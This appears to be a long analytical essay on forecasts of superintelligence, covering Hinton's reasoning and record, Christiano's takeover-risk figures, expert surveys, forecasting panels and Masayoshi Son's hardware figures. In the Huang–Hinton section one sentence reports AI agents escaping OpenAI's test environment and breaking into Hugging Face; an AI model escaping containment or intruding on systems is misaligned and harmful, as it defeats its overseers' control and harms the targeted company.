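In November 2026 Hinton heard a much shorter estimate from Paul Christiano, who was giving the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a research group, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a Danish article based on a report in the Telegraph, quotes Hinton's reaction. He had been telling people that AI would become smarter than them, perhaps within ten years, and was frightened to hear Christiano suggest that it might happen within 18 months.

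Eighteen months from then is May 2028. Christiano gave other figures for different events in the same month. At the lectures he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*). Days later, on a podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the industry did not slow down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

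The one-in-three figure fits well with 18 months. If the chance stays at a third each year, the probability that superintelligence has arrived is:

**1 − (2/3)<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 46% after 18 months**

It passes 50% after about 20 months and reaches 70% after three years. Christiano did not say that the chance would stay constant, so this is only a check that the two figures are compatible.

According to the headline of Sanganee's article, Hinton warns that AI will kill us in three years. The three-year figure comes from Christiano, who described a high risk of takeover, not certain death. A reader who saw only the headline would think Hinton had shortened his estimate by seven years and become sure of the outcome.

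Hinton did not adopt the 18-month figure as his own forecast, though he seems to be moving toward it. Field reports that he now concedes superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. The following week he told Channel 4 News that AI was close to recursive self-improvement, but did not name a year (Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

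If Hinton shortens his estimate, that should count as only a little extra evidence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his view because of METR's findings about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. METR's findings are also the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates. All three forecasts would then rest on the same investigation, and an error in it would make them all wrong.

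### Why he changed his mind in 2023

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that the brain learned better than any machine and that making neural networks more like brains would improve them. In early 2023 he began to suspect the reverse. According to the Chinese profile *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026), he came to think that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and just hadn't reached the same scale yet.

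#### A hundred trillion connections and one trillion

Hinton's first argument is that the largest chatbots store far more facts than any one person, with far fewer connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, while the largest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion. He concluded in an interview with MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us", referring to backpropagation, which he had helped to popularise in the 1980s.

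The comparison is good evidence that backpropagation can pack a great deal of knowledge into few connections. It is weaker evidence that machines learn better overall, because a chatbot trains on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hinton pointed out in 2014 that the brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses but lives for only about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. With so many connections and so little data, a brain has no need to store facts compactly but must learn from few examples, which people still do well.

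Hinton had a reply to this too, which was that people learn a new task quickly partly because they already know so much, and that a language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples once it has finished its main training. This narrows the gap between people and models but doesn't close it, because the model still needed its enormous training first. Hinton's comparison of connections therefore gives little support to the simple lifetime estimate of training compute, which assumes that machines can learn from as little experience as a child does.

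#### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton's second argument, which he has come to stress more, is that digital systems can share knowledge directly. Developers can make thousands of identical copies of a neural network and give each one different data. Each copy calculates changes to its connection strengths based on its data. The system then averages those changes and applies the result to every copy, so each copy learns from the data given to the others.

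People can't share connection strengths directly, as copies of a neural network can, because no two brains have the same wiring. A connection strength that is useful in one brain would be useless in another, so a teacher has to put knowledge into words and a student has to reconstruct it. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information. Copies of a network with a trillion connections can exchange on the order of a trillion bits at once, equivalent to about ten billion sentences, which would take over three centuries to say at one per second.

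The contrast is real but smaller than the numbers suggest. Many of those trillion bits are redundant, since copies that read similar text will produce similar changes. People also pool knowledge through books and institutions, slowly but on a very large scale. The chatbots Hinton was describing shared what they learned only during training, so the copies that later answered users' questions did not learn from one another's conversations.

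The University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, an interview with him from this period, presents the advantage as unexpected. It was unexpected for Hinton in particular because he had been trying to build machines without it.

#### Mortal computation

An ordinary computer keeps its software separate from its hardware, so anyone can copy a trained network to another machine and it will behave the same way. Hinton calls such systems immortal because their knowledge survives as long as a copy does. This requires engineers to make every transistor behave exactly like every other, which takes a lot of power. An H100 chip, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, draws up to 700 watts, not counting cooling. That is 35 times the brain's 20 watts.

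In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton proposed giving up the copying to save energy. An analogue chip could store each connection strength as a conductance and represent each neuron's activity as a voltage. The current through a connection is then the product of the two, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so the chip performs the multiplications and additions that a neural network needs without digital arithmetic.

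Such chips would vary slightly, and each would learn to use its own quirks. Its connection strengths would then be useless on any other chip, and its knowledge would die with it, which is why Hinton called the idea mortal computation. A second chip could still learn some of that knowledge by imitating the first chip's answers, but this is slow for the same reason that human teaching is slow. Hinton wrote that "mortal computation may be the only option" for anyone who wants to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts.

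Backpropagation would not work well on these chips, because it needs an exact description of how the hardware turns inputs into outputs. The paper therefore proposed a learning method in which the network receives real and false examples, and each layer adjusts its own connections to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. On small test problems the method came close to backpropagation but was somewhat slower and often generalised less well. Hinton did not expect it to replace backpropagation where power was not a constraint.

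A few months later he had reversed the argument. Mortal hardware uses less energy, but only digital hardware can share what it learns. He argued in the Romanes Lecture that digital computation is better if energy is cheap enough. AI companies have been willing to pay for the energy so far. If electricity became the limit on AI, mortal hardware might become attractive, but it would lack the ability to share learning that led Hinton to expect superintelligence sooner.

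### No date tied to hardware

Hinton doesn't base any of his dated estimates on a hardware forecast. He compares brains with machines, but he doesn't say in these statements how much computing power superintelligence needs, when developers will have it, or how his date would change if chip production slowed. In 2023 he changed his opinion of a learning method, but the supply of chips had not changed suddenly, and he didn't suggest that it had.

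It is possible to get a hardware date from his comparison, though he didn't do so. Suppose AI needs as many connections as the brain, a hundred times more than the chatbots of 2023 had. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that training data should grow in proportion to the size of the model, so a model a hundred times larger needs 10,000 times as much training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year:

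**log(10,000) ÷ log(4) = 4 ÷ 0.602 ≈ 6.6 years**

Counted from May 2023, that gives the beginning of 2030. If the larger model could be trained on the same data, it would need only a hundred times the compute, and the date would be late 2026. Both dates are close to the early end of Hinton's range, and the calculation doesn't support a date as late as 2043. But Hinton concluded from the same numbers that AI may not have to reach the brain's size if a network with 1% of the brain's connections already knows more than a person.

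His more recent reasons have even less to do with chips. In May 2026 he argued that language models could become "hugely smarter without a lot more data" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He reasoned that a model can draw a new conclusion from its beliefs. If that conclusion contradicts another belief, one of its beliefs must be wrong, and the model can learn by correcting the error. Hinton compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which first imitated expert players and then far surpassed them by generating its own games.

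The comparison with AlphaGo is strongest in mathematics, where a program can check a proof as reliably as it can determine the winner of a Go game. In other fields, when two of a model's claims conflict, there may be no way to determine which one is wrong. If Hinton is right, a shortage of training data threatens progress less than is assumed in the estimates for 2030. But the extra reasoning would take computing power, so chips could matter more.

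Hinton's estimates therefore can't serve as an independent check on the hardware forecasts or as support for them. If someone cites both Hinton and chip trends for 2035, the two arguments happen to agree, but a delay in chip production would change only the one based on chip trends.

### How his earlier predictions turned out

Hinton's best-known failed forecast was in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten.

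The Observation Deck's critical blog post *Fool's Expertise* (2026) describes Hinton's remark about radiology as a prediction that the field would cease to exist by 2021. He didn't say that, but his actual prediction was still wrong, because hospitals needed more radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

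The direction of Hinton's prediction looks right. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. Radiologists still took part in the AI-supported screening, and AI had not generally replaced their reading of scans by the end of Hinton's original five years.

The Observation Deck attributes the mistake to Hinton not knowing enough about the job. Radiologists do much more than interpret images, and he would have learned that if he had asked them. The post argues that AI experts often make confident claims about other fields in this way. This is a fair objection to much of what Hinton says about jobs, but less so to his estimates of when AI will be smarter than people, because how well neural networks learn is his own subject. However, that date also depends on chips,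 electricity and investment, about which he has no special knowledge.

Hinton's radiology prediction also contained two errors that affect a superintelligence forecast differently. He treated one task as the whole job. That error would mostly disappear with a superintelligence, which by definition would be better than people at nearly all the intellectual parts of a job. He also underestimated how long AI would take to master the task itself, and he could easily repeat that error.

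In most of his other wrong forecasts, Hinton expected progress to be slower than it was. In 2015 he expected advanced AI no sooner than 2070, and until 2023 he thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 years away. Hardly anyone who follows the field closely would defend those dates now. In May 2026 he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. Within six months, Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of other mathematical results. The best human mathematicians may still be better at choosing which questions to ask, but a decade already looks too long.

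At least one of Hinton's forecasts with a specific timeframe was about right. In 2015 he told the Guardian that computers would have something like common sense within a decade. By 2025 chatbots could answer most everyday questions about how people and objects behave, although they still made odd mistakes.

Hinton's forecasts were too early for radiology, too late for AI in general and probably too late for mathematics. These cases are too few to measure his accuracy, and the errors run in both directions, so nobody can correct his present estimate by adding or subtracting a few years. He has been better at predicting which methods would work. He kept developing neural networks through decades when most AI researchers saw little value in them, and in 2012 he and two students built the network that won the image-recognition contest and convinced much of the field that the approach worked.

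### Huang's charge and Hinton's reply

In September 2026, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang about Hinton's estimate of the danger from AI. Huang replied, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," and cited Hinton's advice about radiologists as an example (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He also objected that a 10% chance of disaster was "not grounded on science" and wasn't scientific just because a scientist had said it (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

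Hinton answered in the Guardian three weeks later. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents talking to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened". By then, agents that had escaped OpenAI's test environment had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

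Hinton and Huang were mostly arguing about the probability of disaster, which Hinton has never claimed to know with much precision. He called his estimate of 10 to 20% "just a wild guess" in 2025 and used the same words about such estimates on CNN in August 2026. Reporters disagree about what the figure refers to. PPC Land describes it as the chance that AI takes control from people, Scribner as the chance of societal collapse, and Lichtenberg as the chance of human extinction within 30 years. Huang is right that the figure isn't based on a calculation, but a risk can be worth acting on before anyone can calculate it.

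"All of his predictions" is an exaggeration when applied to the dates. The ranges Hinton has given for superintelligence since 2023 begin in 2028 or 2029, so none of them could have failed by September 2026. Huang also had a reason to want less alarm about AI. He was running Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, and he complained in the same interview that the alarm was hurting the industry. His motive doesn't make the radiology example any less true.

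Hinton's reply does little to support the dates either. The bus comparison explains why a 10% risk deserves attention, but it would apply equally if superintelligence were five or thirty years away. His range of "4 to 19 years" is also specific enough to turn out wrong, which is hard to reconcile with his saying that he predicts nothing specific. If AI has not overtaken people by 2044, his ranges from 2023 and 2025 will both have been wrong. If Christiano is right about the next 18 months, superintelligence will arrive near the start of the first range and before the second begins.

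## What other experts and forecasters say, and how far to trust them

Hinton gives only his own view, but several groups have surveyed AI researchers to learn what the field as a whole expects. They hope that individual errors partly cancel out when many answers are combined.

### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", and 170 replied. The term meant a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person at most jobs. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

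They also asked how soon a machine would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to the sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and might be predisposed to expect it early. The objection matters more for superintelligence than for human-level AI. The most-cited authors' median date for human-level AI was 2050, only ten years after the conference group's 2040. But they gave a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, compared with the conference group's 90%.

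AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers those from 2022 and 2023. These surveys use a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

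| Survey year | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of human-level AI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

Respondents in all four surveys were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. For the AI Impacts dates, each person gave three combinations of year and probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves rather than taking a simple median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

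The researchers' 2047 date is for human-level AI, though people often quote it as their date for superintelligence. Asked in the same survey how soon after human-level AI machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", respondents gave median chances of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 24 years, or around 2071. The same calculation for Müller and Bostrom's survey gives 19 years, or 2059. Adding medians like this is crude, and a machine that beats human workers at every task already meets much of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Still, the typical respondent did not expect the transition of a year or less that Davidson's model produces.

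### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts asked half the respondents to name the years by which they would give human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It gave the other half a set of future years and asked how likely human-level AI was by each. Someone with settled beliefs would answer both versions consistently, but in 2023 the answers to the first version gave a 50% chance by 2040, and the answers to the second gave a 50% chance by 2057. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally, and its published date of 2047 falls between the two.

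Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a larger difference. In 2023 it moved the date from 2047 to 2116, which makes little sense because machines that can do every task can also do every job. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median answer in one version was 40 years until machines could do every human task, but 50 years until they could do the job of AI researcher alone. When the survey asked for the chance within twenty years, the median was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

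Grace and her co-authors don't know the cause. In the occupations version, people first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may remind them of obstacles. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although they were told to ignore that.

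Expert surveys like those by AI Impacts are better at showing how forecasts change than at giving a date. AI Impacts used nearly the same wording in 2022 and 2023, but in the year after ChatGPT's release the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for occupations 48 years earlier. Respondents also differ greatly. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those from North American universities expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

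### What researchers think hardware contributes

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade if one input had been scarcer. For hardware, the researchers imagined that computing costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20. The table combines the 2016 medians with those in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Change over the decade | Less progress (2016) | Less progress (2022) |
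|---|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

The most direct evidence of how much people who build AI think hardware matters comes from two surveys that asked them about the inputs to AI progress. Hardware ranked first or joint first both times, and in 2023 it again had the largest estimated effect, but the other inputs were not far behind. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

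The researchers' answers of 50% and 60% are hard to take literally. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall in the price of computing is 54% of a twentyfold fall, so progress would have been 46% slower if it depended only on the logarithm of computing per dollar. The researchers gave higher figures even though they also thought algorithms and data mattered a great deal.

One explanation is that the inputs depend on each other. Cheaper chips let researchers train on more data and test more algorithms, so without them some of the other gains would be lost too. Another is that people misunderstood the question, which Grace and colleagues suspect because so many answers in 2023 were exactly 0% or 100%. Only 64 people answered the hardware question in 2016, and its wording may also have pushed their answers up, since it used 75% as an example answer while the questions on data, funding and algorithms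 used only 20%.

Taken at face value, the medians mean AI would advance at 40 to 50% of its present pace if computing costs fell about half as fast from now on. The 24-year wait in the 2023 survey would become 48 to 60 years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model gives a similar result, since halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon. However, the survey question concerns the price of computing, and companies can offset slower price declines by spending more, as they have for a decade.

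Researchers seem to have given hardware less weight before deep learning became dominant. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents could choose any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Faster hardware was chosen by 37%, compared with 48% for cognitive science and 40% for neural networks. None of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation, the approach behind many of the early dates forecast from hardware.

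### Panels and forecasting groups since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on questions such as geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, in which the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

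The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which the panel made in April and May 2026. It counts an AI as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such an AI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave a date of 2047.

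These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and they become later without that assumption. If AGI has only an 80% chance of arriving this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median is about 2057. The overall chance by 2039 is about 20%.

Superforecasters had been far more doubtful in 2022. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and about 20% by 2050. They disputed the inputs to Cotra's model as well as its date. According to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, they differed substantially from her on hardware costs, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency.

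Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, give much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on the site fell from about 50 years to about five, or around 2030 counting from 2025. This holds even for a definition of AGI that includes robotics, though that definition doesn't require the AI to carry out long projects or make original discoveries. The forecasters choose to take part and are probably more interested in AI than most people, which may make their dates earlier.

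Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The article appeared nine days after the AI Futures Project's November revision and gives a similar reason for the earlier dates, that AI is speeding up research. The two revisions should therefore count as only slightly more than one piece of evidence.

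Sentinel's and the LEAP experts' forecasts are more than twenty years apart, too large a gap for their different definitions to explain. Some of it is due to timing, since the LEAP survey closed on 11 May, before METR's investigation of Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical results. A new survey might well give earlier dates, but the experts' estimates would have to move a long way to reach 2028.

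### Company leaders and sceptics

The people who run AI companies know about unreleased models, and they also profit when investors expect rapid progress.

| Leader | Company | When | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly in "a few thousand days" |
| Robin Li | Baidu | 2024 | AGI | More than 10 years away |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 |
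| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI that matches humans at any task | 2030–2035 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 2026 | "Powerful AI" that could do most or all jobs | "Much less than 5 years" |

Three thousand days after Altman's statement is December 2032. In his 2025 forecast, Amodei wrote that the system he described would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic had somewhat over a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the hardware is arriving roughly on his schedule. The system has not arrived, but his forecast period runs until the end of 2027.

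Financial interest can't explain all of these dates, because company leaders have similar interests and still disagree by a decade. It is a better reason to distrust the earliest dates, which can help a company raise money, than to dismiss every company forecast.

In a survey of 475 AI researchers published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Voss (2026) cites the survey in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, a headline that repeats the error other outlets made in January about Kokotajlo's median. The AAAI question did not ask when AGI would arrive. Someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect a new approach within five years, as Yudkowsky did.

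François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, argued in 2024 that the industry's focus on large language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. He has since co-founded Ndea, a company pursuing a different approach, so he too has a stake in the answer. The results in mathematics since then make his claim harder to defend, because they came from systems developed from the models he criticized. He could still be right that those systems learn unfamiliar tasks less efficiently than people do.

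The psychologist Gary Marcus made a more testable mistake. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

### Whether expert dates have been informative

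Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of human-level AI cluster around "in 25 years or so", whenever anyone asks.

The oldest poll fits that pattern poorly. In about 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. One said ten years, 17 said twenty, 19 said fifty and 25 said more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom print these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) quotes a similar summary. The 17 who expected it by 1992 were badly wrong, but they were a minority. At a conference in 2006, about four fifths of 123 participants thought machines that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years away or would never exist.

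The AI Impacts surveys don't show a constantly receding date either. From 2016 to 2022 the date hardly moved, so the wait shortened by about a year each year, as it should if people are forecasting a real event. In the next survey, the date moved 13 years earlier. A smaller survey from 2019 does give a hint of a receding date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a date of 2060 overall, but people who had also answered in 2016 moved from 2062 to 2076. That group was small, and the change could be due to chance. LEAP's conditional median of 2050 was 24 years away, as the AI Impacts date was in 2023, but LEAP asked different people a different question.

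None of this shows whether the dates are right, because the event has not happened. Forecasts over shorter periods can already be checked, and lately most have underestimated progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less.

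| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks AI completes with 80% reliability | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

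Companies work hard to improve on benchmarks, so benchmark scores may rise faster than general ability. This is a stronger objection to Todd's assessment than possible bias. He had argued in a 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he might be inclined to conclude that fast forecasts were right, but he scores his own forecasts as too slow, and anyone can check the figures.

LEAP's forecast for longer tasks also looks slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 50% reliability, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

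The largest known forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve long-standing problems of this kind by 2050. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median was about 2054, or 29 years away. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the December 2024 survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported followed in November.

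Experts have also expected some things too soon. Of 18 milestones that AI Impacts compared between its 2016 survey and the later ones, 15 had their expected dates move later. The short deadlines set by prominent people have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny and made up of deliberately attention-grabbing claims. One of the four misses is a prediction that came true late, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, a level many companies have since reached. The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace by February 2026, a figure they later raised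 to about 75%.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Stretching the timeline in Amodei's January 2025 forecast by the same factor of one to three gives a range from 2026 to early 2034. The rule is based on one period of unusually fast progress and on much easier targets than superintelligence, but applying it is more sensible than believing the dates or ignoring them. For technical abilities, the recent record supports dates earlier than the survey medians.

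The record of past forecasts doesn't favour earlier dates for everything. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who makes every expert date earlier because researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics would probably expect transformative AI too soon, since it is defined by economic change.

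## What has to be true for 2035 or 2040

People who forecast superintelligence for 2035 or 2040 rarely show their reasoning. But Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, attached hardware figures to his 2035 forecast, so anyone can check whether the figures are consistent with each other and whether the industry is on course to reach them.

### Masayoshi Son's 2035

At a conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Son forecast AI 10,000 times smarter than a human brain by 2035, as Bloomberg's *Softbank's Son Says Nvidia Is Undervalued as Super AI Looms* (2024) reported. He thought this would take 400 gigawatts (GW) of data centre power, 200 million chips and a total investment of $9 trillion, according to Wallstreetcn's translated transcript, *Masayoshi Son* (2024).

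Son's figure was $9 trillion, though news reports disagree. Business Insider's *Nvidia stock is undervalued* (2024) quotes him in English as saying "$9 trillion is not too big, maybe too small." The Reuters story by Bridge, *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035*, gave $900 trillion, which would be about eight years of the world's output. Wallstreetcn's headline gave $900 billion, although the transcript below it has $9 trillion.

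Son's figures imply:

**400 GW ÷ 200 million chips = 2 kilowatts per chip**

**$9 trillion ÷ 200 million chips = $45,000 per chip**

The power figure is reasonable. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with cooling and other equipment, and newer chips draw more. The cost looks too low. Vulcan Post's *Nvidia undervalued even at current market cap* put the price of Nvidia's AI chips as high as $30,000 to $40,000 each in 2024, which would leave little of Son's total for buildings, networking and power stations. His total works out to $22.5 billion per gigawatt, less than half of Jensen Huang's highest estimate of $50 billion. At Huang's price, 400 GW would cost $20 trillion, so Son was probably right that $9 trillion was "maybe too small".

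#### Is power growing fast enough?

The world's AI chips needed about 10 GW at the start of 2026. Reaching 400 GW by the end of 2035 means growing 40-fold in ten years, or doubling roughly every 23 months. With cooling and other equipment included, the starting figure is about 20 GW, and doubling every 28 months is enough.

Actual growth is faster than that. On current trends in chip sales and efficiency, AI's power demand doubles about every 14 months, which would take it from 20 GW to 400 GW by early 2031. If that pace lasted only until the end of 2029, demand would reach about 210 GW, and growth of 11% a year after that would be enough to meet Son's date.

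The total could still be hard to supply. If the United States kept its 72% share of AI compute, it would need nearly 290 GW for AI. Epoch AI thought going beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort. Son described 400 GW as more than the country's total power, a slight exaggeration, since American power stations generated an average of 477 GW in 2023.

Chips are less of a problem. At the present growth rate, the world will have 200 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2028. Chips should also be much more efficient by 2035. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, 400 GW in 2035 will supply nearly 600 times as much computing as the world had at the start of 2026.

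#### Would that hardware make AI 10,000 times smarter?

Son's hardware forecast is therefore plausible, and possibly too cautious. But in the interview he gave no reason why this much hardware should produce AI 10,000 times smarter than a person, and nobody has a scale for measuring that.

Suppose superintelligence means as much processing as 10,000 brains. At Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10,000 H100s would be enough, and companies already had bigger clusters in 2024. At the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for simulating a brain's electrical activity, it would take 100 billion H100s, or 500 times Son's number. Processing may also be a poor measure of intelligence. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one equal-sized step of ability, 10,000 times the compute adds only four steps.

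Son argued in Riyadh that the investment would pay for itself. According to Vulcan Post, he assumed that superintelligence would be useful for only 5% of the world economy. In ten years that would be worth about $9 trillion a year, so the world would recover the whole cost in one year. This might persuade someone to invest if 200 million chips could produce superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they could.

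Son's forecast of ten years seems to be a round number. Quartz reported that he had already told SoftBank's shareholders in June 2024 that AI 10,000 times smarter than people was a decade away. In Riyadh he described 2035 as ten years away, and in August 2025 the forecast was still ten years, according to Newsio's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025). In his June 2026 *CEO Message*, Son told shareholders that he wanted to bring superintelligence to life in his 70s, which will last until about 2037. He no longer said how many times smarter than people it would be and described it as "guided by wisdom", which is even harder to test.

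Son gave 2035 as his date for superintelligence, not for AGI, which he defines as AI equal to the human brain. Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in 'Super-AI' isn't that much, says SoftBank CEO* confused the two when it reported that he had quietly delayed AGI from three years away to 2035.

Son has a large financial interest in these forecasts. SoftBank owns about 90% of the chip designer Arm, and its total investment in OpenAI is due to pass $60 billion by the end of 2026.

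#### Five trillion dollars a year

In July 2026 Son made a larger forecast, that by 2040 AI would need $5 trillion of investment and 3,000 GW of power every year, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. He called the spending "a rounding error" if AI revenue makes up 20% of world GDP by then. GDN Online reported that he did not explain how he got the $5 trillion or the 20%. In an interview for TIME's *Masayoshi Son, Japan's Most Notorious Investor, Is Betting Everything on American AI*, he predicted that superintelligence and robots would account for only 10% of GDP in 10 to 15 years.

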